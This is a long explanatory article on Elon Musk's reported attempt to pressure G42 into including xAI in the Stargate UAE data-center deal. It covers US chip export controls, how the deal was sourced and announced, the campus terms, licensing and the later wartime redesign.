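# Elon Musk's reported pressure on the Stargate UAE deal

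## Musk, OpenAI and the Emirates before May 2025

In the spring of 2025 Elon Musk tried to get his AI company, xAI, into an AI data-center deal in Abu Dhabi, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 May. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, by Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown, reported that Musk had warned officials at the Emirati firm G42 that President Trump would not approve their plan with OpenAI unless it included xAI. Trump and US officials reviewed the terms and went ahead, and on 22 May the partners announced the project, Stargate UAE, without xAI.

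Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with Sam Altman in 2015 and has since fought it in court. His company xAI makes a competing chatbot, Grok. Stargate UAE needed the American president's consent because of the chips it would use.

### Why Washington had a say

AI chips are processors that perform many calculations at once, and developers need tens of thousands of them to train and run large models. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. An export license is the US government's permission to ship such a product to a particular foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets one.

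CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes two ways a data-center chip can require a full license for restricted destinations under the October 2023 rules. The first is a "total processing performance", a score for the operations it can perform per second, of at least 4,800. The second is a score of at least 1,600 combined with a density of at least 5.92 points per square millimeter of advanced silicon. Officials probably added the density test because buyers could otherwise combine many weaker chips that each stayed under the old threshold.

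US export controls depend on a chip's destination as well as the chip itself. The first controls, in October 2022, covered only China and Macau. By August 2023, Nvidia had disclosed a new license requirement for some customers in the Middle East, according to a filing quoted in Inquirer Business's *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD*. That October, the Biden administration extended the controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, uses the United Arab Emirates as its example of a newly covered country. The change applied to the UAE because it was in "Country Group D:4", a list of states that raise concerns about missile technology.

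This was not formally a ban, and CSET's reading was that BIS would approve most applications for countries in that group unless the customer had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The problem for the Emirates was delay, and concern about China caused the delay. A Chinese company might rent remote access to chips in Abu Dhabi that it could not legally buy, and G42 had a history of Chinese investments and Chinese equipment. According to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, G42 told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms and scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. CSIS was only partly persuaded, because Bloomberg had reported that the stakes went to another Abu Dhabi fund under the same sheikh.

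Semafor reported that the Biden administration approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 in 2024, and CSIS cited reports of further licenses late that year for a site that Microsoft operates. Emirati officials still resented the system, and one complained to the CSIS group about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors".

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. The rule set up a worldwide licensing regime with restrictions that varied by perceived risk, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It also capped the number of chips that American firms could sell to most countries. The UAE was one of them, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

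On 13 May 2025, shortly before Trump's Gulf tour produced a run of AI deals, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that its officials would not enforce the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It promised a regulation to formalise the withdrawal and, later, a replacement rule. A year on, there was still no replacement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had by then requested a decision from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. The office decided in May 2026 that the press release was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. The decision had little practical effect because the office cannot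 make BIS enforce anything.

The announcement of 13 May changed little for the Abu Dhabi project, because it removed the cap but kept the license requirement. Controls on certain Middle Eastern countries that predated the Diffusion Rule stayed in force, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert at the time, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Every sale of advanced chips to the UAE still needed the government's approval, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Anyone who told G42 that Trump might not sign off was therefore referring to a power the administration did have.

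That power shrank only in July 2026. A new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* in the Federal Register (2026), lets the Emirati government and a list of approved companies, including G42, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, receive advanced chips without a license. Everyone else in the country still needs one. G42's place on the list expires on 6 April 2027, and the company must become American by then or reapply.

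### What the Emirates wanted and what they offered

The UAE is a small, rich oil state looking for its next source of income. Government strategists told the CSIS group that they wanted AI to supply 20 percent of the country's non-oil output by 2031. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, oversees most of the money and decisions. He chairs G42 and heads MGX, a technology investment fund that G42 set up in March 2024 with the sovereign fund Mubadala and a state AI council. MGX's backers expect it to reach $100 billion in assets. An American executive who does business with either company is ultimately dealing with a senior official of a foreign government.

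Plans for data centers in the UAE had far outgrown the licenses. CSIS learned that G42 and its data-center subsidiary were building three sites there for Microsoft, with a combined 160 megawatts of power, enough for nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. G42 hoped eventually to build ten to a hundred times what its Microsoft agreement covered. Officials then prepared a site in Abu Dhabi, the future UAE-US AI Campus, that could hold five gigawatts, about thirty times as much as the three Microsoft sites together. According to Mattioli and colleagues, no single site in the United States came close. The UAE attracted American companies because it offered plentiful energy and fast construction, which they were struggling to find at home.

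Mattioli and colleagues described the campaign for chips as a lobbying effort that combined huge investment pledges, approaches to influential chief executives, and support for a Trump-family business. Its most visible moment was Tahnoon's trip to Washington in March 2025. Trump received him in the Oval Office on 18 March, and Tahnoon then had dinner with Vice President Vance and members of the cabinet. Three days later the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) announced a ten-year, $1.4 trillion Emirati investment framework covering AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing.

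It is hard to say how much of that money was new. Reuters reporters Holland and Maccioni noted in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* that some of the items were already public, and they identified an aluminum smelter as a new pledge. The largest sum listed, up to $100 billion for AI data centers and energy, was for a partnership that MGX, Microsoft and the investment firms BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners had launched the previous September. The new development was that Nvidia and xAI had joined it.

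Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also spoke with Musk on 19 March about "avenues for collaboration" in AI and other technology, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan Engages with U.S. Tech Leaders* (2025). The council reports that Tahnoon met the heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta that week, as well as Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Its account does not mention Altman, but the omission matters little because CSIS had already recorded repeated meetings between him and the sheikh.

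The Trump administration gave the go-ahead after the visit for an agreement that would let the UAE buy far more chips and would include a data center for an American AI company, according to people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to the Journal. Several companies could eventually use the campus. G42 chose OpenAI for the first site and negotiated terms with it and a group of other firms. The Journal does not explain why G42 preferred OpenAI to xAI, in which Tahnoon had also invested.

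### Donor, adviser, competitor, plaintiff

According to the Journal, Musk spent about $300 million on Trump's 2024 campaign, which made him one of the most powerful donors in Republican politics. After the election he became a close adviser to the president and the leading figure in the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting task force. He was formally a special government employee, as Dezeen noted in *Elon Musk's Boring Company to build transport tunnel "like a wormhole" in Dubai* (2025). Such employees serve temporarily and may keep their outside businesses, subject to ethics law. Musk kept running several companies, including Tesla and xAI.

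Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after a power struggle in which, by OpenAI's account, it refused to let him take control. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman for allegedly betraying the company's founding nonprofit mission, dropped the case a few months later, and filed again in August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*. The revised complaint grew to 26 claims over 107 pages, including an allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to eliminate competitors such as xAI by making investors promise not to fund them. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Altman rejected the offer the same day, as Clark and Metz (2025) reported in *Altman says 'no thank you' to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*.

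Musk was advising the government while suing, bidding for and competing with OpenAI, whose foreign projects needed government approval. These facts are on the public record and do not depend on the Journal's unnamed sources. They do not show that Musk used his government position against OpenAI.

### The January 2025 quarrel over Stargate

Musk and the White House had already fallen out once over an OpenAI project. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump joined Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle to announce Stargate, a venture to build AI data centers in the United States. *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (Nolan, 2025) describes a plan to invest $100 billion at the start and $500 billion over four years. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The initial investors were SoftBank,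 OpenAI, Oracle and MGX.

Musk was in the White House complex that day and had no warning of the announcement, according to Mattioli and colleagues. He complained to aides that the backers lacked the money, then said so publicly on X, which he owns, in reply to OpenAI's post about the project: "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority."

Altman answered politely at first, calling Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time". In a sharper second reply, he told Musk that the claim was wrong, "as you surely know", and invited him to visit the first site, where work had already begun. Altman added that what was good for the country was not always best for Musk's companies, but that he hoped Musk would mostly put the country first in his new government role. Altman was publicly accusing Musk of a conflict of interest, four months before the Journal's story about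 Abu Dhabi.

The president's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, backed the project and said that Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives over Musk's. Others around the president were angrier, and Politico quoted an unnamed Trump ally who accused Musk of abusing his relationship with the president. Asked on 23 January whether the criticism upset him, Trump said it did not: "He hates one of the people in the deal."

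That remark resembles what happened in May, when Trump took Musk's objection for a personal grudge and stood by the deal. But the Abu Dhabi project needed federal approval for its chips, and Musk could threaten that approval. The US project was privately funded, and chips that stay in the United States need no export license, so Musk could embarrass the project but had no federal chip approval to threaten.

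### Musk's own Emirati partners

The Emirates were also investing in xAI, Musk's rival to OpenAI. On 23 December 2024 xAI (2024) announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors including MGX, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding. The announcement does not break down the sum, but Mattioli and colleagues call MGX a large investor in the round. Less than a month later MGX was a founding investor in Stargate and, according to the Middle East Institute, was preparing to contribute $7 billion. Tahnoon had backed both sides, and the March partnership then brought xAI into another of MGX's ventures.

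Musk's second tie was to Dubai, a separate emirate with its own ruling family and budget. In February 2025 his tunneling firm, the Boring Company, signed a memorandum of understanding there at the World Governments Summit, where Musk presented the project by video link. The memorandum was "to study the implementation" of a 17-kilometer line with 11 stations, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends MoU signing between RTA and The Boring Company* (2025), although the Journal described it as a deal to build an 11-mile network of tunnels. The parties did not agree to start the work until a year later, as the same office announced in *RTA signs agreement with The Boring Company* (2026). When Musk took up the OpenAI deal with G42 in the spring of 2025, the tunnel was still a feasibility study, and MGX's stake in xAI was the firmer connection.

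## What the Journal reported and how those involved responded

### The sequence in May 2025

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in mid-May 2025, and he and his AI adviser, David Sacks, wanted to announce OpenAI's Abu Dhabi data center before the tour ended. Shortly before it began, Musk learned that Altman would be on the trip and that a deal was in the works. White House officials told Mattioli and colleagues that Musk grew angry and then said he would come too.

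On 13 May, Musk and Altman were both guests at a lunch in Riyadh with Trump and the Saudi crown prince, according to DW's *Trump helps Gulf states become AI powers amid China fears* (2025). That week, Musk announced in Saudi Arabia that SpaceX had approval to offer Starlink satellite internet to companies there, and his brain-implant company, Neuralink, announced a clinical trial with the health ministry in Abu Dhabi, as Hvistendahl, Ruiz and Mac (2025) reported in *Gulf deal-making spree also benefited Elon Musk and his family*.

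On 14 May Musk was in Qatar, waiting in a receiving line with Trump's other wealthy supporters to shake the president's hand before a dinner with the emir. Pager, Haberman and colleagues reported this in the New York Times article *A disillusioned Musk, distanced from Trump, says he's exiting Washington*. A senior White House official told CNBC that Musk was not in the UAE when the deal was signed. The official probably meant the agreement between the US and UAE governments, which unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus on 15 May. Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the campus, followed on 22 May.

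The Journal reported on the reasons for the delay in July, in an article by Keach Hagey and two of the three original reporters, which ran in the Greek newspaper To Vima as *How Sam Altman Outfoxed Elon Musk to Become Trump’s AI Buddy*. On 14 May, officials briefed the traveling press on an announcement that Trump and OpenAI were to make the next day. Musk heard that Altman planned to stand with the president, and began complaining to Trump's aides and to his own contacts at G42. Trump had to leave a meeting to deal with the complaints. G42, worried by Musk's outbursts, withdrew the announcement, and the journalists were told to hold their stories. To appease Musk, the White House agreed to wait a week and to send nobody from the US government to the event.

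The July account differs from the May article, in which Musk complained, officials reviewed the terms and Trump went ahead. Musk did not get xAI into the deal. But if the July account is right, he kept Altman from appearing beside the president, and the White House missed its own deadline.

The two articles also differ on when Musk found out. In May the Journal reported that he knew of Altman's plans before the tour, and Pager and colleagues also date his objections to the days before it. The July article seems to say he found out around 14 May, but he cannot have first learned then that Altman was there, since the two men had been at the same lunch the day before. Musk most likely knew about the deal and Altman's trip beforehand, and learned on the 14th only that Altman would share a stage with Trump.

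The Journal gives no date for the call on which Musk warned G42. It could have been one of the complaints of 14 May, or earlier.

The Journal published its first report on 28 May, and that evening Musk confirmed on X that his time in government was ending. The timing is weak evidence of a link, since his term as a special government employee was due to expire that month anyway. Pager and colleagues reported that people close to Musk traced his disillusionment to Trump's tariffs and to the roughly $25 million he had spent on a losing candidate for a judgeship in Wisconsin.

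### Who told the reporters what

The most serious claim, about Musk's call with G42, has the thinnest sourcing. "People familiar with the matter" told the Journal that Musk had worked hard to derail the deal if it left out xAI, but only "some of the people" described the call. The Journal does not say whether they were on the line or heard about it later, or whether they worked for G42, OpenAI or the US government. The warning that the plan had "no chance" is the reporters' paraphrase. They do not quote Musk, so his exact words are unknown.

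White House officials told the Journal that Musk did not want a deal that seemed to benefit Altman, and one said aides had discussed how best to calm him down. The officials were well placed to describe what went on around the president, but less so to know what Musk told a company in Abu Dhabi, and the Journal does not attribute its account of that call to them.

A White House official gave some further support to the claim that Musk wanted xAI included, telling the New York Times that Musk had complained to Sacks and others about the project and had sought a place in it for his company. This account covers what Musk sought in Washington but does not establish what he told G42.

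CNBC's *Musk-Altman AI rivalry is complicating Trump's dealmaking in Middle East* also partly confirmed the Journal's story. One unnamed person familiar with the matter told CNBC that Musk had intervened to get xAI involved and had argued that Trump would not approve the deal, which matches the core of the alleged warning. But CNBC does not mention a call or specify who heard the argument, and its source may have been one of the Journal's.

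CNBC reported a delay of "several days", and the Journal reported a date "a week later than initially hoped". These accounts are consistent, since the planned date was 15 May and the actual one was 22 May. They may differ on the cause. In May the Journal did not explain the delay, but it noted that the partners still had details to complete, which might have been reason enough to wait. CNBC said the delay came from the White House and others having to deal with "blowback from Musk", though it did not attribute that sentence to its source. By July the Journal was also blaming Musk.

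Leavitt, the press secretary, was the only person who spoke on the record. She told the Journal that this was "another great deal for the American people". CNBC printed a longer version of her statement, which opens with the framework agreement that the United States and the UAE had signed, so she was praising the arrangement between the governments more than OpenAI's site. She did not mention Musk, and she neither confirmed nor denied the story. OpenAI declined to comment to CNBC, and Musk did not respond to the Journal, CNBC or the New York Times.

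### A forecast, a threat or a bluff

If Musk did tell G42 that its plan had no chance without xAI, he could have meant it as a forecast, a threat or a bluff. How seriously to take the episode depends partly on which he meant.

Musk's statement to G42 was an honest forecast only if he believed that Trump would refuse the deal. He knew the president well, so G42 had reason to take his opinion seriously. But most of the signs suggested that Trump would approve. The administration had already given the go-ahead for such a deal, and Trump had dismissed Musk's attack on the American Stargate in January. The date of the call is missing, and it affects how to judge what Musk said. If he called before officials reviewed the terms, he might sincerely have expected them to object. If he called after they had decided to proceed, and knew of their decision, he was telling G42 something he knew to be false.

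Musk's remark to G42 was a threat, rather than just a prediction about Trump, only if he meant that he would use his influence against the deal unless G42 met his condition. The best evidence that he meant this is that he was pressing Sacks and other officials at around the same time, and so was trying to change the decision he was predicting. However, no source claims that Musk told G42 he would get the deal stopped. He may not have needed to, because the people on the call would have understood from his government role and campaign spending that he could take the matter to the president.

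If the threat was a bluff, Musk knew he could not carry it out. His influence was shrinking by then. Pager and colleagues reported that Trump hardly mentioned him in public on the tour, and that Gulf officials seemed more interested in Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy to the region. Trump had also been displeased to learn from the press that Musk was about to receive a sensitive Pentagon briefing on China. But the deal going through without xAI does not prove he was bluffing, because a sincere threat could also have failed. Musk also still had enough influence to get the president out of a meeting and delay an announcement by a week.

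Of the three readings, a plain forecast is the hardest to believe, because Musk was lobbying for the outcome he described. There is no evidence of what he thought he could achieve, which would help show whether he was making a threat or bluffing. The difference probably mattered less to G42, which had to weigh the risk of ignoring him. It eventually conceded on the timing but kept xAI out.

### The fairness argument

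The White House described Musk's actions more mildly. A senior official told the Journal that Musk had raised concerns about the deal and had "relayed his concerns about fairness for all AI companies". A senior White House official gave CNBC almost the same sentence, and another unnamed official, or perhaps the same one, gave the New York Times a similar account. The similar wording suggests an agreed line, so these don't count as three separate confirmations. The argument is also an official's summary of Musk's position, and Musk has not made it under his own name in any of this reporting.

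The argument is still reasonable. The site depended on Washington's approval, and none of the reports mentions a tender or published criteria behind G42's choice of OpenAI. Trump was then going to announce the deal alongside OpenAI. Any competitor, whether xAI, Google or Anthropic, could fairly object that the US government was backing one developer.

G42 was the customer and was free to choose its partner. OpenAI was getting one gigawatt of a planned five, and according to the Journal's July account in To Vima, later portions would go to other companies, "most likely" including xAI. xAI therefore stood to lose first place on the campus, which had some value, but it was not shut out.

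Musk's request also fits poorly with his argument about fairness. Someone worried about fairness for all AI companies might have asked for an open competition, or for a promise that every American developer could apply on the same terms. The New York Times reported that Musk did raise the position of other companies, but the specific request officials remembered was to include xAI, which would have produced two favored companies instead of one. Some officials said he did not want Altman to benefit, a motive unrelated to fairness.

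Taking a fairness complaint to Sacks would have been ordinary lobbying if Musk had not also worked for the government. But if the call happened as the Journal described it, Musk also told a foreign company that its approval depended on including his own firm. The official's account doesn't cover that, and concern about fairness doesn't explain it.

### Altman's prediction and his reversal

Altman had said publicly that he did not expect Musk to use political power against competitors. At a New York Times conference on 4 December 2024, he said it would be "profoundly un-American" to use political power to hurt competitors and help one's own businesses. He did not think people would tolerate it or that Musk would do it, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it would be ‘profoundly un-American’* (2024). A month later, he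 told Bloomberg that he expected plenty of other hostile behavior from Musk, but not that, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power*.

It is hard to know how much Altman believed this. He had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and was trying to build a relationship with an administration in which Musk was about to have great influence. Openly accusing Musk would have helped him very little at that point, and by saying publicly that he trusted Musk, he set a standard he could hold him to later without giving anything up.

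In June 2025, on the first episode of the OpenAI Podcast, Sam Altman withdrew the prediction he had made after the election that Musk would not abuse his power in government to compete unfairly. "I regret to say that I was wrong on that," he said, according to a transcription by the financial site Barchart. He called it unfortunate for the country and said he was grateful that the administration had "done the right thing".

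Altman's remarks put a named person behind the accusation, which the Journal's report had lacked, but they add little evidence. He does not mention Abu Dhabi or a call in the words Barchart quotes. Barchart connected the remarks to the Emirati deal, which is plausible because the episode listing for OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what's next* includes a segment on Stargate. But he spoke of "these things" in the plural, and he may have had the January quarrel in mind as well. He also did not explain how he knew. His company had been negotiating with G42, so he could have heard about the warning directly, or he could have read about it in the Journal. He was also a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so he had a motive to describe Musk's conduct as an abuse of power.

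The other half of Altman's prediction, that people would not tolerate such behavior, held up better, since the administration approved the deal without xAI. He had good reason to be generous about this in public, because OpenAI still needed the government's goodwill. If the Journal's July account is accurate, officials gave Musk a week's delay and kept their own people away from the announcement, so they tolerated more than Altman suggested.

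Musk, G42 and Sacks do not appear to have publicly described the call or denied that it took place. The nearest thing to sworn evidence came out a year later in the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. *Musk v. Altman* (Chaedrol, 2026), a summary of reporting by the technology site Ars Technica, mentions deposition testimony that Musk "complained to White House officials" about Stargate while he was a special government employee. The summary describes the American project and does not mention Abu Dhabi.

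## The agreement, its partners and xAI's later position

xAI lost first place on the UAE-US AI Campus, but the terms of the deal left room for it later. Those terms came out in two stages: the American and Emirati governments announced theirs on 15 May 2025, and OpenAI, G42 and four other companies followed a week later.

### Two announcements

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus at a palace in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The 5-gigawatt campus would cover ten square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would build the campus and operate it with "several US companies". The project was part of a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

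The department also announced that day that work was starting on a 1-gigawatt data center within the campus. On 22 May, the companies described Stargate UAE as a 1-gigawatt cluster on the same campus, so the two are almost certainly the same project. If so, the delay the Journal attributed to Musk held up the companies' announcement and Altman's moment with Trump, but not the project, because the governments had already unveiled the first gigawatt on the original date with Trump present.

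The companies' joint release, which SoftBank published as *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), included a photograph of twelve people. They are Emirati royals, officials and company executives, including Altman, and none represents the US government. This fits the Journal's July account, in which the White House agreed to send nobody, though the photograph may not show everyone who attended. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* still stressed the deal's official backing, describing the agreement as developed "in close coordination with the U.S. government" and thanking Trump for making it possible.

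### What each partner does

Khazna, G42's data-center subsidiary, builds the cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle operate. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, its latest AI servers at the time. Cisco supplies the network and its "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network.

SoftBank's role is unclear. The release lists the company as part of the collaboration but describes no task for it, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, offered only general support. SoftBank handles the finances of the American Stargate, but the partners did not give it that job in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to pay for the buildings there, according to people who spoke to Mattioli and colleagues.

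The release also does not specify who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. The entry is part of a directory of large data centers that the research group compiles from satellite images and company disclosures.

The agreement offered OpenAI access to Emirati users and government agencies as well as a gigawatt of computing power. The UAE would become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide, and the two sides planned to use OpenAI's tools in government, energy, health care and education. Larry Ellison of Oracle said the platform would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the most advanced AI models. A company that joined the campus later could rent just as much space, but it would be selling to agencies that already had a supplier. Being the first supplier was probably the most valuable advantage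 xAI lost.

### Money and security

The UAE agreed to invest in the United States as well as at home. The partners said publicly only that Emirati entities would expand their investments in US digital infrastructure, including Stargate. Mattioli and colleagues reported a firmer obligation, under which G42 would have to fund a project of similar size in the United States. Their sources were unnamed, but the US government has since supported the main point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, but gives no sum.

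In January, Musk had said that Stargate's backers did not have the money. The Abu Dhabi agreement included a promise of Emirati investment in the venture, so his competitor stood to gain capital in the United States as well as computing power in the Gulf.

The security terms were meant to keep unauthorized users from obtaining or accessing the chips. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments said they would strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which verify who is renting the computing power. They reserved the campus's computing resources for approved cloud providers and American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers. Reuters later reported that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

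As a further safeguard, G42 has been testing a monitoring system that uses cryptography to track the work done on its clusters and lets American partners check it in real time, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised the system but called it voluntary. The embassy's page is promotional and offers no independent test of how well the tracking works.

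### The chip allowance and xAI's place on the shortlist

The best-known number in the deal, 500,000 chips a year, comes from two unnamed sources who described a preliminary agreement to Reuters, whose report ran in Malay Mail (2025). The agreement would let the UAE import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 20 percent, or 100,000 a year. The other 400,000 would go to American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that might want data centers in the country.

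Stargate UAE takes up one fifth of the planned campus, leaving four gigawatts for other tenants. Its 200-megawatt first phase, one twenty-fifth of the campus, would probably hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. That is roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Stargate UAE needs about 500,000 chips and the full campus about 2.5 million, or five years of the entire national allowance. G42's own share would fill only one 200-megawatt phase a year. These figures are rough, since later chips may use more power, but they suggest that permission to buy chips would limit tenants as much as campus space would.

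xAI was already in line for that permission. Mattioli and colleagues reported that it was on a shortlist of American companies with conditional approval to buy most of the 500,000 chips. They did not say what the conditions were. A place on the list also did not give xAI a building, which it would still have had to negotiate with G42. But G42's choice of OpenAI for the first site did not take xAI off the list. In October 2025 Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining four gigawatts, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. He did not name them in that remark.

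The Journal did not report when xAI joined the shortlist, which would help show whether Musk's pressure worked. If officials added the company after he complained, he won something valuable even though he failed to get into Stargate UAE. If xAI was already on the list, the wider framework had a place for it even while he was telling G42 that its plan would fail without xAI. Musk complained to officials shortly before the two governments unveiled the framework, so either order is possible. The simpler explanation is that xAI's place had little to do with him personally, because any list of large American AI developers in 2025 would probably have included it.

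### Licenses and construction

The first export licenses under the agreement took about five months. In October 2025 the US approved the sale of several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to American customers, including Oracle, for projects in the UAE, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 received permission in November to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). That limit was about a third of what the first phase probably needs.

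Construction moved faster. In early December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, said that more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported his promise that the first 200 megawatts would be ready by that quarter. By May 2026, a year after the announcement, the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived in the country, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington.

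The July 2026 rule that exempted approved companies from chip licenses also upgraded the UAE's general export-control status. It moved the country from Group D:4 and a similar group for chemical and biological weapons to Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for more license exceptions. Officials cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

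According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the exemption for AI chips applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, and state-owned corporations do not qualify through listed government agencies. The rule does not define what G42 must do to "become" a US company and so keep its temporary place on the list. xAI, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft are listed without an expiry date.

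The rule treats xAI the same as OpenAI for chips in the Emirates. Unlike G42, both companies can also use another exception to bring in equipment such as thermal cameras for data-center security. The Federal Register entry names "X.AI LLC" and extends the approval to a listed company's subsidiaries. SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, is not on the list, so it would have to apply separately to receive chips in its own name.

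### War and redesign

By the time the licensing problem had eased, the campus faced a physical threat. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

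The map appears to have been accurate. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was targeted by Iran during the war. The site's location had not been public before. The Straits Times ran the Reuters report on 11 September as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them said that the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design would include air defenses, such as drone and missile interceptors. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect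 the cost and schedule. It put the price of Stargate UAE alone at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" in line with the security expected of critical infrastructure. That reply is consistent with the report, because two of Reuters' sources said the first phase would go ahead, with some added protection from aerial attack, and only the rest would probably move to other places. G42 neither confirmed nor denied that officials were rethinking the other four gigawatts.

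*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, supports the claim that building continued. It cites people familiar with the matter who said state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi site after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war.

### Whether the first phase is running

The first 200 megawatts do not appear to be running as of early December 2026. Al Mubarak promised the third quarter, but by June the expected date had slipped to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first phase as a future milestone and gave no specific date. The partners originally promised only 2026, so they have less than a month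 left to meet that target.

Epoch AI's timeline entry for 1 December 2026 describes the first two buildings as operational, but it is a forecast based on satellite images from November 2025, when the buildings were partly complete, so it predates the war. The same page, updated on 18 November 2026, gives the site's current power as zero. The Emirati embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026 on its website, but G42, OpenAI and Al Mubarak have all given a figure of 200 megawatts.

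Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. G42 said in October 2025 that the work would take three years, which points to late 2028.

### xAI in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

Within six months, Musk found a partner elsewhere in the Gulf. On 19 November 2025 he announced that xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, using Nvidia chips. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025), he made the announcement alongside Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at an investment forum in Washington where Trump and the Saudi crown prince were also speaking. The planned center was half the size of Stargate UAE and two and a half times as large as its first phase. Musk had left his government post by then, so xAI could attract a state-backed Gulf partner without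 it.

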